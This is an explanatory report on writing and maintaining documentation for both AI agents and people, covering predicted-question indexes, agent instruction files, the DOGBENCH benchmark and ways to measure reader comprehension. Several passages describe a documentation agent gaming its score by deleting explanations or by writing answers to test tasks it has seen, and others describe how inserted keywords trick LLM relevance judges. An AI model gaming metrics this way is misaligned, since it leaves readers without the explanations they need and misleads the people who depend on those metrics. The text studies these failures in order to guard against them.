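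In the toy example with two-number embeddings, the full payments page had a similarity of 0.71 to "How many times do we try a payment?" If one of its predicted questions matched perfectly, its score would rise to 0.5 × 0.71 + 0.5 × 1, or about 0.85. A predicted question about the bank's threshold would do the same for searches about the bank. Splitting the page into two chunks would raise the scores further, by giving each search a perfect match, but adding predicted questions leaves the explanation unchanged.

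Predicted questions don't remove the incentive to cut the sentences about the bank, though. Deleting those sentences would still raise the page's score for the first question from 0.85 to 1. That is about half the gain there would be without predicted questions, but an agent under steady pressure might still delete them. The separate index protects the source text only if the agent lacks permission to edit it.

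Kuo and colleagues tested the method on five public collections, including financial and medical ones. The average nDCG@10 scores were as follows:

| Where the predicted questions go | BM25 | Contriever (dense) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| At the end of the indexed text | 0.369 | 0.363 |
| In a separate index | not tested | 0.399 |

Almost all of the dense retriever's gain came from keeping the questions separate. That retriever, Contriever, is an old model, and a newer one might gain less, as stronger retrievers did with DocOpt.

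Bad questions can hurt retrieval even when they are kept in a separate index. When the original doc2query's questions were stored this way, the share of relevant documents in the top 100 fell on four of the five collections. Generating more questions doesn't solve the problem either. On the financial collection with BM25, doc2query's score peaked at about 100 questions per document and then dropped.

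An invented question is a fairly mild error, but an invented answer could mislead the person or model reading it. If the index wrongly linked the payments page to "How do we refund a payment?", the page would turn up in the wrong searches, but its text would still be accurate.

### A map of the site and plain copies of its pages

Other text for machines is meant for agents that visit a website. An llms.txt file lists a site's documentation pages with short descriptions, so that an agent can decide which to open. Some documentation platforms also offer a plain-text copy of each page in Markdown, without the web version's menus and scripts. Adding ".md" to the page's address opens this copy.

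The llms.txt file is useful only if an agent requests it. In *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents*, Borysenko (2026) set up a small documentation site with such a file and recorded every request. Borysenko gave the site's address to nine coding agents and six AI assistants, including Claude Code, Cursor and ChatGPT, and told each to get the documentation from it. None requested llms.txt in any of three trials in February and March 2026.

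The test gave tools little reason to open llms.txt, because each tool already had the address of the page it needed and the site had few other pages to find. A tool looking for one page among thousands might have more reason to open such a list. But publishing the file doesn't guarantee that anything will read it.

The case for Markdown copies is somewhat better. Only two of the nine coding agents ran a full browser, so most of the others would probably miss text that a page's scripts add after it loads. A Markdown copy would include that text. Borysenko, who works at Cisco, recommends considering llms.txt but didn't measure whether it improves answers.

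### Markdown documentation that helped on one platform

Clean copies are no help if the documentation itself suits the agent badly. In Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation*, agents carried out tasks on three business platforms by writing commands. Some runs gave them the official documentation as Markdown files. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed:

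| Platform | Sonnet 4.6, no documentation | Sonnet 4.6, documentation | Opus 4.6, no documentation | Opus 4.6, documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow (IT support) | 73.6 | 67.3 | 79.1 | 81.2 |
| GitLab (software development) | 76.5 | 79.1 | 80.2 | 78.7 |
| ERPNext (business records) | 67.6 | 72.3 | 76.8 | 76.3 |

With documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed about ten more of the 207 tasks on ERPNext than without it, and 21 fewer of the 330 on ServiceNow. Bechard and colleagues, who work for ServiceNow, attribute the difference to how the pages are organised. Each ERPNext page describes one kind of record, its fields and how to create it, which is close to what the agent has to do. ServiceNow's pages mostly explain the web interface to people, and its API reference lists every function without indicating which to use for common tasks. Agents that read it chose needlessly complicated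 methods and used many of their permitted steps on reading.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it. ServiceNow is more widely used than ERPNext, so the model's training data may have covered it better, which would leave less for added text to improve. Neither effect appeared with the stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6. The ERPNext gain is also small enough to be due to chance.

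In a separate experiment, Sonnet 4.6 worked through the tasks in order and kept its own notes. Its success rate rose by 3.4 points on ServiceNow and 5.3 points on ERPNext, and the cost per ServiceNow task fell by 44%. The notes were mostly about pitfalls and field names. One was that the ERPNext setting `so_required` does the opposite of what its name suggests.

A person could easily make the same mistake with that setting, so the warning also belongs in the source text. If it stays in the agent's notes, it will help the agent but not the next employee. A company could treat such notes as reports of gaps in its documentation and have someone check each one and add it to the relevant page.

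### Instruction files for coding agents

Many software projects keep a file of instructions for coding agents, usually named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The agent's software loads the file at the start of a session, without a search. In *Agent READMEs*, Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a sample of 332 files. They found testing instructions in 75.9%, details of how to write the code in 70.8% and the system's architecture in 68.1%. Only 14.8% covered security.

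The evidence from controlled tests on whether these files help is mixed, according to a review in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (Gao and Chen, 2026). Lulla and colleagues reported efficiency gains, while both Khatri and Gloaguen and colleagues had mixed results on tasks. A fourth study, *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, found that random rules helped as much as carefully chosen ones.

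Some of these results are compatible, since an agent can finish sooner without succeeding more often. If the result for random rules holds up, part of the benefit may come from having any rules at all rather than from what they say, which would weaken the case for spending time on good ones. A company could check this by running the same tasks with its own file, with no file, and with a file of the same length about another project.

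Agents also don't follow these files consistently. *From Overload to Insights* (Fuchs, Gelisio and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built for scientists at European XFEL, an X-ray research facility, and tested in 13 one-hour sessions with staff. An AGENTS.md file contained the agent's instructions for analysing data. Fuchs and colleagues kept revising the file between sessions, but the agent's behaviour still varied with the language model, its reasoning setting and the wording of the instructions. They recommend enforcing steps that must happen every time in program code. For the payments service, a check that rejects any limit above three would be more reliable than an instruction not to set one.

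### A knowledge base with directions for agents

In *Knowledge-as-Skill*, Wu (2026) applies the same approach to a whole knowledge base. A file called SKILL.md describes what the knowledge base covers, when to use it and when to stop looking. Each folder has an index.md file that lists the folder's contents with a one-sentence description of each. Every document begins with metadata giving its topic, its sources, who last verified it and the date after which it may be outdated.

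An agent asked about payment limits would first use the short description from SKILL.md to decide whether the knowledge base was relevant. It would then read the rest of that file, open the main index, choose the payments folder and check the descriptions there. It would read the full payments page only after these steps.

Wu tested the design on 200 customer-support questions about 6,221 help articles from Wix, a company that sells website-building software. A language model graded the answers, and the table compares the grades with those reported for Corpus2Skill, a similar system that builds its folders automatically:

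| Measure | Knowledge-as-Skill | Corpus2Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the reference answer | 0.889 | 0.767 |
| Coverage of the needed information in what the agent read | 0.816 | 0.708 |
| Support for the answer in what the agent read | 0.810 | 0.859 |
| Average number of turns | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The two systems used different language models and prompts, so the better answers may have nothing to do with the folders. Wu calls the comparison directional and didn't test ordinary RAG with the same model. The extra turns, though, are what one would expect from an agent that reads several indexes before reaching a page. Cochran's experiment kept the wiki's text and the model the same, so it is better evidence that short descriptions make answers cheaper, though it found almost no change in quality.

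### What coding agents open

Gao and Chen analysed 557 coding-agent sessions that developers had shared. Agents searched, read, wrote or edited a documentation file 3,033 times in these sessions. In 60.5% of these cases, the file was written for or by agents. API references, the subject of much documentation research, accounted for 1.3%.

The table separates out the 1,615 occasions on which an agent was looking something up:

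| Kind of file | Share of all interactions | Share of look-ups |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for agents | 35.4% | 33.7% |
| Agents' own working notes | 25.1% | 23.7% |
| README files | 6.5% | 5.5% |
| Architecture documents | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| API references | 1.3% | 2.3% |

These figures cover only files inside the project's repository. Gao and Chen couldn't see what agents read on websites, where many API references are, or what the models had learned in training. They also missed code comments. The figure for API references is therefore a poor guide to how much agents use them overall. The figure for instruction files may be too low, because it doesn't count the times they load automatically at the start of a session.

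The sample also overrepresented sessions with less common agents. When Gao and Chen corrected for this, files written for or by agents made up about half of look-ups. The share for working notes is even less certain, because a language model sorted the ambiguous files and no person checked its labels.

Gao and Chen suggest that projects with limited time should prioritize their instruction files. But agents might open an instruction file out of habit and learn little from it, while a rarely opened page on payment limits could prevent an expensive mistake. The study didn't measure whether reading any of these files improved the code. Agents were less likely to run a test in the three steps after consulting documentation than at other times, and the study recorded no case in which an agent explicitly checked its work against a document.

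### When the two versions disagree

Suppose the AGENTS.md file for the payments service contains the instruction "Never set the limit above three." The bank then raises its threshold to eight, and an engineer updates the payments page but not AGENTS.md. People now read that a limit of six is safe, while the coding agent still won't set it above three. An engineer who doesn't know about the instruction might spend an hour looking for the cause. It would be worse if the bank lowered its threshold to four and nobody updated the instruction, because the agent could then set a limit of three and get an account locked.

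Such leftovers are likely because of how people maintain these files. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues studied 2,303 instruction files and found that developers changed most of them repeatedly, usually by adding text. A typical change to a Claude Code file added 57 words, while a typical change to any kind of file deleted fewer than 15. In a sample of 100 changes, 66 added instructions and at most 19 removed any. Gao and Chen also cite research that found outdated instructions and files that keep growing.

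Agents sometimes edit AGENTS.md files themselves. In a separate set of 33,097 code changes that agents had proposed, 692 included such an edit. An agent's mistake can therefore become an instruction to the next agent, so Bechard and colleagues recommend treating an agent's stored notes as untrusted input.

People can open an AGENTS.md file and read it. A standard readability formula rated the typical Claude Code file as difficult, but its scores correlated only weakly (0.19) with one inspector's own impressions, and the files with the worst scores often had the fullest explanations. Predicted questions are harder to inspect because, at 30 per document, a store of 10,000 documents would have 300,000 of them, too many for anyone to read. A reviewer could read a sample, along with any question that often retrieves a page people then reject.

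Separate text for machines needs upkeep even when nothing goes wrong. Wu acknowledges that someone has to maintain the indexes and that automatic summaries may be inaccurate. Fuchs and colleagues say that the value of llms.txt depends on consistent maintenance and on whether web crawlers use it. If people write the second version by hand, they have to make every correction twice.

### Generating the machine-side text from the page

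Software can take over most of this work if the source text remains the only place where anyone edits a fact. The software would record which page and version each piece of machine-side text came from. When someone changed the page, it would delete everything derived from the old version and generate replacements from the new one. An assistant could use the machine-side text to find the page, but would answer from the page itself and link to it so that an employee could check the answer.

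How much damage an outdated piece could do in the meantime depends on whether it states a fact:

| Machine-side text | Example for the payments page | If the bank changes its threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted question | "Can we raise the cap to four?" | Still leads to the right page |
| One-line description | "Explains the limit on payment attempts" | Still correct |
| Markdown copy | The full page | Wrong until the software replaces it |
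| Hand-written instruction | "Never set the limit above three" | Possibly wrong until someone notices |

This suggests applying Pan and Yu's rule for index documents more widely, so that text for machines points to facts instead of restating them. The instruction could become "Read the page on payment attempts before changing the limit," which would stay correct whatever the bank did. But the agent would have to open another file, and Gao and Chen recorded no case of an agent following a link from one document to another. Their method may have missed some cases, but a company should still check that its agents open the page.

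Generated descriptions should likewise name only a page's topic, which gives an agent less reason to rely on the description alone. A model asked to summarise the payments page might write "Limits attempts to three because the bank locks accounts after five failures," which leaves out the client library's extra attempt. An agent that relied on this summary could conclude, without opening the page, that a limit of four was safe.

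If the source text contains only "Maximum attempts: 3", thirty generated questions and a description will help people and agents find the page, but they will learn nothing about the bank from reading it.

### When agents open whole pages

Much of the advice about self-contained chunks assumes that a language model will see one section without the rest. This is less likely to be true of agents that open files. In Borysenko's test, nine of the 15 tools fetched the page in a single request. The coding agents in Gao and Chen's study read documentation files 1,328 times and searched them 282 times. An agent that has the whole payments page doesn't need the service's name in every paragraph, and it can add four and one as easily as an engineer can.

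Splitting the page might then make things worse for machines as well as people. An agent that opened only the page with the limit would have the same problem as the engineer with the fragment, and it might not look for the other two. Fuchs and colleagues found that API reference documentation alone wasn't enough for their agent, which missed details when the documentation was incomplete or superficial. They expect examples of complete workflows to help both scientists and agents, because the examples supply context that a list of functions leaves out.

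The agent still has to choose the right file. ServiceNow's documentation has about 61,000 pages, too many to open one by one, so it still helps to give each page a clear title, a one-line description and the words people search for. A page can also be too long. One Cisco guide that Borysenko describes is 193,217 tokens, about the size of the entire knowledge base that Anthropic would give a model without retrieval. Few tasks would justify reading all of it, and dividing it by task would probably help human readers too.

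Many workplace assistants still retrieve chunks, so the older advice isn't obsolete. But a company can now follow much of it without changing the page, by adding context and predicted questions to the index. The payments page is three sentences long, and there is no good reason to split it for either kind of system.

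## Scoring a documentation agent by what its readers need

Machine-side text can improve retrieval without changing the source text, but someone still has to keep the source correct. A company that gives this job to an agent needs a way to tell good edits from bad ones. It could score each edit by whether readers get what they need from the page, which is harder to measure than a search ranking.

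### A benchmark that includes changes needing no edit

*DOGBENCH* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents can update software documentation well enough for an experienced technical writer to accept the result. It has 292 items from open-source projects such as Helm, PostHog and Mautic. Each item gives the agent a project as it was before a real change, plus either the new code or a report of something missing from the documentation. The agent gets one attempt. It should edit the documentation for 205 of the items and change nothing for the other 87.

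The benchmark includes those 87 items because needless edits add details that nobody can use, make the useful ones harder to find and take up maintainers' time. Pan and Yu's editing rules for KBGym addressed a similar problem. Liu and colleagues estimate that for every routine code change that needs a documentation update, about six do not.

Each of the 205 items that need an edit has its own rubric, with about 16 pass-or-fail criteria on average. An edit's score is the percentage of applicable criteria it passes, with a deduction for each prohibited error, such as an invented command. Some criteria are critical, meaning that failing just one would be enough to send the edit back. An edit that fails a critical criterion can't score more than 60.

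Suppose a new version of the client library adds two attempts instead of one, so the payments team lowers its limit from three to two. An agent updates the limit on the payments page but leaves the sentence that says the library adds one attempt. An engineer who trusts that sentence could raise the limit back to three, and a failing card would then reach five attempts and get the account locked. If the edit passes nine of ten criteria and fails only this critical one, its score is capped at 60 instead of 90. But an edit that passes all the critical criteria and only five of the ten overall would score 50, so the dangerous edit still ranks higher. Liu and colleagues chose the cap as a matter of policy and didn't derive it from maintainers' decisions.

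An agent's overall score combines the average quality of its edits, $D$, with the percentage of no-edit items it correctly left alone, $N$. A missed edit counts as zero in $D$. The two are combined with a harmonic mean:

$$C = \frac{2DN}{D+N}$$

An agent that edits everything has an $N$ of zero and therefore scores zero overall, and so does an agent that never edits. The results on the 117 items that Liu and colleagues kept private were as follows:

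| Agent's model | Edit quality | No-edit items left alone (%) | Needed edits delivered without a critical defect (%) | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 Max | 34.1 | 77.1 | 26.8 | 47.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.1 | 48.6 | 39.0 | 46.2 |
| GLM 5.2 | 30.1 | 82.9 | 23.2 | 44.2 |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 34.6 | 60.0 | 24.4 | 43.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 27.1 | 85.7 | 24.4 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.8 | 57.1 | 20.7 | 40.0 |
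| GPT-5.5 | 42.0 | 28.6 | 36.6 | 34.0 |

Which model ranks first depends on how the two scores are combined. An ordinary average would have put GLM 5.2 first and Claude Opus 4.8 second, although Opus had the lowest edit quality of the seven models. GPT-5.5 came last because it edited 25 of the 35 items that needed no edit. If it did the same on routine changes, a project would get about four needless edits for every needed one, though the benchmark's no-edit items may be harder than routine ones.

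These scores are already dated, because several of the companies have since released newer models that would probably do better. Liu and colleagues also ran each agent only once per item.

### What the edits left out

Liu and colleagues also audited 1,267 edits for specific problems. Only 6.1% contained invented content, but 45.5% left out part of the reader's task, such as a decision, a step or a way to recover from an error. In 26.5% of edits, the main task was covered but supporting information, such as reasons, limits or examples, was missing.

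One agent correctly documented how to select an older version of a data-sharing standard in Strawberry, a programming library. But it didn't explain that people may need to do this when they upgrade Strawberry while an older program still depends on that version.

In 36.0% of cases, the agent described a setting or function without working out how readers would use it. In 30.1%, it stopped looking after finding the first plausible page to edit and missed others that needed the same change. In 6.4%, it found the correct fact but then dropped or contradicted it while drafting.

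The audit shows that agents often leave reasons out of documentation even when nobody rewards them for retrieval. It is weaker evidence about how agents restructure existing documentation, since most of these agents were adding new information. A curation agent that splits the payments page starts with a page that already includes the bank's rule, so it only has to keep it.

### How well a rubric stands in for a reader

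One language model researched each project and wrote the rubric, a model from a different family challenged the rubric, and a model graded the edits. Nobody tried to complete a task using the edited documentation.

Project maintainers checked parts of this process and agreed with 41 of 42 automatic decisions about whether an item needed an edit. The automatic rubrics covered 90.9% of the criteria that maintainers had produced themselves. In a separate check, the grading model agreed with human reference verdicts in 93.9% of 330 pass-or-fail decisions, though one of the paper's authors had settled disagreements in the reference verdicts.

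Maintainers also disagreed about what good documentation is. One favoured self-contained pages, while another preferred to give readers a little information at a time. The guides on writing in chunks differ on much the same point, so a rubric from one expert partly measures that expert's taste.

Each rubric also took a maintainer 30 to 60 minutes, even in a familiar project. Liu and colleagues first tried two other methods. In one, a model answered questions using the edited documentation, but the questions were often too broad or concerned technical details that didn't reflect readers' goals. DeepRefine and WikiLoop base their rewards on question answering, so they may have the same weakness. The other method turned the documentation into tests that a computer could run. It worked well for step-by-step procedures, but a test could fail for reasons unrelated to the edit.

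Still, rubrics can catch errors that human reviewers missed. Four edits that people had written and merged failed a critical criterion. One procedure stored a credential in one part of a system but ran the program that needed it in another, so the program couldn't use the credential.

Liu and one co-author work for Promptless, which builds documentation agents. The company could benefit from evidence that general-purpose agents do this work badly. The released test software and development examples make the results easier to check.

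### Judges that respond to the question's words

A company could skip the rubric and ask a language model to grade how relevant a page is to a question. This costs far less, but keywords can mislead both retrievers and some models.

*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2024) compared nine models with human judges on 4,222 passages. The human judges labelled about a third of the passages relevant, while GPT-4, given a short, basic prompt, labelled 53% relevant. The passages GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant tended to contain more of the question's words than those it correctly rejected.

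To test this directly, Alaofi and colleagues made passages of 100 random words and inserted the question at a random point. GPT-4 gave about 26% of these the highest grade with the basic prompt, and fewer when the prompt asked for an explanation. GPT-4o was much more resistant. Overall, GPT-4 had agreed with the human judges about as well as people agree with each other, so a company that checked only overall agreement would have missed the problem.

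All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, but two studies from 2026 found related problems in newer ones. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models by adding one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. When the sentence answered the question in different words, most of the models gave the passage a middling grade. When it only repeated the question, Gemma gave most passages the highest grade, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly resistant.

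Yu, Li and colleagues also found that shortening a passage lowered its grade, even when another model had confirmed that the meaning was unchanged. Dense retrievers tend to prefer shorter passages, so the two biases might partly offset each other, but a company would be unwise to rely on that.

Vo, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) found in *The Effect of Multi-Lingual and Keyword Adversarial Injection on LLM Relevance Judgment* that adding the question's wording also made two larger open models accept more irrelevant passages. A filter designed to remove planted instructions was less reliable against keywords, which look like ordinary content.

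Repeated questions almost never misled the models that Tamber and Lin tested, so these results don't mean that every model is a bad judge. A company can test its own judge by inserting common questions into a few unrelated pages and checking whether the grades rise. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the model or the prompt.

A judge could pass this test without measuring understanding. A page that reads "How many times do we try a payment? Maximum payment tries: 3" is relevant to the question, so even a perfect judge of relevance should grade it highly. To measure understanding, the judge would need a more demanding criterion, such as whether the page gives an engineer enough information to decide if a limit of four is safe.

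### Averages and floors

Suppose a company does measure both audiences. For three versions of a set of pages, it has a retrieval score and the share of reader tasks that people complete correctly. The scores in this example are invented:

| Version | Retrieval | Human success | Equal average | Harmonic mean | Human success of at least 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pages | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.69 | Yes |
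| Keyword-heavy fragments | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.725 | 0.70 | No |
| Original pages plus machine-side text | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 | Yes |

The ordinary average and the harmonic mean both rank the fragments above the original, even though people fail 40% of tasks with the fragments and 20% with the original. The harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores, but the fragments' scores aren't unbalanced enough for that to change the order. Requiring a human success rate of at least 77% rules out the fragments, however well they do on retrieval.

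All three methods pick the version with machine-side text, so the choice of method wouldn't matter if the agent always found that version. The choice matters when the agent can only edit the source text, or when it makes many small edits and compares each result only with the previous version.

The company could also give human success more weight. Any weight above about 0.56 would put the original ahead of these fragments. But if another set scored 1.00 on retrieval with the same human success, the weight would have to exceed 0.67. So the company would have to guess how much the agent might improve retrieval. With a floor, it only has to decide how much human success it is willing to lose.

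Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026), in *CAPO*, compared these approaches on a different kind of text, the standing instructions given to AI customer-service agents. The aim was to complete more tasks while staying within limits on requests for human help, unnecessary tool use and the length of the instructions. CAPO starts with a weight on each limit and raises it whenever the best candidates break that limit. With one limit, applied to the documentation example, the score would be

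$$J = \text{retrieval} - \lambda\,(0.77 - \text{human success})$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight. If $\lambda$ starts at 1, the fragments score 0.68 and the original 0.63. The fragments miss the floor by 0.17, so in the simplest form of the method $\lambda$ rises to 1.17 and then to 1.34. At that point the original leads, by 0.64 to 0.62. The weight would then drift down again because the original is above the floor, so the company should still reject any final version below it.

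CAPO met every limit in all six combinations of model and task type. Two methods with fixed weights did so in one combination each. A third method, which keeps a candidate unless another beats it on every measure, never did. That method would also have kept the fragments in the example, because no other version matches their retrieval score.

Enforcing limits can reduce the number of tasks completed, though. On one set of airline tasks, the agent completed 45% with CAPO's instructions and 55% with the original instructions, which broke two of the limits. The method also depends on accurate measurement. When Dong and colleagues added random noise to the measured costs, the final instructions broke at least one limit in two of the three types of task.

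A floor that is too high can also stop all progress. If nobody could score above 0.85 on the payments page, for example, a floor of 0.90 would reject every edit, including good ones. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026), which adds limits to the training method that DocOpt uses, describes choosing thresholds as a general problem and warns that one impossible limit can stall training.

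Limiting how much an agent may change is simpler, but it doesn't protect understanding, because even a small edit, such as deleting the sentence about the bank, can confuse readers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an edit budget limits changes to the text, but someone still has to test their effect.

### Testing readers on a sample

A minimum success rate for human readers requires testing employees on tasks such as deciding whether a limit of four is safe and explaining why.

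Ruling out a small loss takes many answers. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) describes two ways to test a guardrail metric, a measure that a change must not worsen too much. An inferiority test looks for evidence that the change caused harm. A non-inferiority test passes the change only if there is good evidence that any harm is smaller than a set margin. The non-inferiority test is safer for a floor because an inferiority test on a very small sample will usually find no evidence of harm, even when the harm is real.

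In the example, the margin is three percentage points, from 0.80 to 0.77. Under common statistical settings (a 5% chance of passing a version exactly at the floor and an 80% chance of passing one as good as the original), the company would need about 2,200 answers for each version. With a margin of ten points, it would need about 200. Detecting a drop as large as the one with the fragments would take about 60.

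Few companies could collect 2,200 answers about one page, but they could combine answers from many pages. If each answer took five minutes, a test with 200 answers for each of two versions would take about 33 hours of staff time. That is practical once or twice a year, or before letting an agent edit the whole store, but not after every edit. Oversampling pages where the agent deleted or split an explanation also makes sense, because the risk is highest there.

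Large tests with human readers are possible, and at least one has favored AI rewriting. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load* (2025), 4,563 people read either original texts or versions simplified by a language model with the aim of losing as little information as possible. Those who read the simplified versions scored 3.9 percentage points higher on multiple-choice questions. The result was similar whether or not they could look back at the text. The texts came from fields such as medicine, law and finance, and the questions tested comprehension, so the gain may not carry over to decisions about software.

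Asking people whether they like a page is cheaper, but the company learns less from it. In a small experiment in *Natural Language-Focused Software Engineering via Code-Documentation Equivalence* (2026), programmers did three tasks with the original descriptions of some code and three with AI-written ones. They found the AI-written descriptions more helpful. They also felt more confident and found the tasks easier with them, but those two increases weren't statistically significant.

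An average can also hide harm to a minority of readers. Suppose only 10% of the payments page's readers are new engineers, and their success falls from 0.80 to 0.50 while everyone else's stays at 0.80. The average falls to 0.77, which just meets the floor. New engineers need the explanation most, so they should have their own floor.

The company should also compare each version with the original pages or with the best version so far. If it allowed each version to score three points below the previous one, ten edits could lower human success from 0.80 to 0.50 without breaking the rule.

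Finally, the agent shouldn't see the test tasks. If it knew the test included a question about a limit of four, it could add "A limit of four is not safe" and delete the reason. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends using protected evidence of quality to decide when to stop optimising, and the same precaution applies here.

### Checking that the reasons survive

Between reader tests, a company could check automatically whether the important reasons are still on each page. Asking a language model if anything is missing is a poor way to do this.

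*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested models that check AI-written clinical notes against a transcript of the consultation. The notes in each pair were identical except for one error. When the error was an addition or alteration, eight simple judges gave the flawed note the lower score in 79 to 94% of pairs, counting ties as half. When the error was a missing fact, they did so in only 50 to 63% of pairs, and guessing would achieve 50%.

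A similar gap appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), models reviewed lists of acceptable answers. Qwen2.5-72B, an older model, caught 86% of the wrong entries but only 37.5% of the missing ones.

Listing the facts in the transcript first and then looking for each one in the note helped. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version that did everything in one request caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions. The eight simple judges could not reason before answering, so newer models with settings that allow more reasoning might do better.

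Even the low rate of false alarms would take up reviewers' time. If an agent made 1,000 edits a month and 50 of them lost something important, a check with the first method's rates would flag about 12 of those 50, along with about 26 harmless edits. It would be useful alongside the other checks but couldn't replace them.

A list for the payments page could have three items: the bank locks an account after five failures, the library adds one attempt, and a limit of four would be unsafe. The list needs the third item because an agent could keep the first two facts and drop the conclusion. Someone should write or approve the list before the agent starts editing.

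Missing content is easier to find in documentation than in clinical notes because the company still has the old page. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), even models given both the original and the edited text had trouble identifying what was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a strong model at the time, scored 69.6% on a measure that penalises both missed deletions and false alarms. But ordinary comparison software can highlight every deleted sentence. This works best when the agent makes small changes, as with itemised updates, because a fully reworded page would be highlighted from top to bottom.

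### Undoing edits and reviewing them

A check for deletions won't catch reasons that are still on the page but are now wrong. Laban and colleagues attributed only 22 to 27% of the damage done by two Claude 4.6 models to deletion, compared with 70 to 73% for two weaker models. Most of the rest was distortion. Such an agent might keep the sentence about the bank but change five failures to four.

The company should therefore keep every old version of a page and make each edit easy to undo. Storage is cheap, and many documentation systems already keep a history. The difficulty is noticing the mistake early enough. By the time an account gets locked, the agent may have made twenty more edits that build on the wrong number, and someone will have to work out which to keep. Those decisions are much easier when the edits are small and separate and each has a stated reason.

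Human review could catch mistakes earlier, but the evidence on how much it catches isn't very encouraging. In *Who Writes the Docs in SE 3.0?*, Yamasaki, Joshua and colleagues (2026) studied documentation-related changes in popular open-source projects, 1,478 from AI agents and 519 from people. They found 119 files that a person edited after an agent. The person deleted nothing in 34.5% of those files. Where the agent had added more lines than the person later deleted, an average of 86.8% of the agent's lines remained.

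Agents' text tends to stay, which may mean that people accept it with little scrutiny or that it was good. Reviewers may also have asked for corrections before accepting a change. Yamasaki and colleagues didn't examine review discussions or lines that people added.

People also miss omissions when they do check. In an experiment by Biro and colleagues, cited by Fox and colleagues, physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught only about a quarter to a third of each type of planted problem, omissions and errors. Unlike the simple AI judges, the physicians weren't much worse at noticing missing information than wrong information.

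A company could make review more effective by showing deleted sentences first and choosing some reviewers who don't already know the subject. A payments engineer can check whether the page is correct, and a colleague from another team can try to work out from it whether a limit of four is safe. If both review every edit, the agent may save little time, so it would be more practical for both to review only edits that remove or split an explanation, and for one person to approve corrections to spelling and links.

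### When few people read the pages

This effort may seem misplaced if AI agents do most of the reading. Yang (2026) reports that agents made up 66% of measured July traffic to documentation hosted by Mintlify. GitBook (2026) reports that agents made 51.8% of intentional reads on its own sites during one week in April and May. Both companies sell documentation software and promote its usefulness to AI, but they have good data on their own traffic.

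These shares count every visit equally, though one agent may request several pages to answer a single question. Mintlify still recorded 105 million human page loads in July. The figures cover documentation on websites, so a company's internal pages may have a very different mix of readers.

Many agents also read on someone's behalf. If engineers get all their answers from an assistant, the company can run the reader task test on the assistant's answers. It could ask the assistant whether a limit of four is safe, give the answer to an engineer and check whether the engineer makes the right decision. This test would still detect the loss of the bank's rule, unless the assistant could find the rule somewhere else.

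Requiring a minimum score for how well people understand the page itself makes less sense for text that only agents use, such as an agent's working notes. A reasonable approach is to measure whether the agent completes its tasks and keep the notes clear enough for a person to investigate when something goes wrong.

People rarely need the payments page, but a mistake could lock customers out of their accounts. A company that chose test pages by traffic would probably never test it, so the sample should also include pages where a wrong decision would do serious harm.
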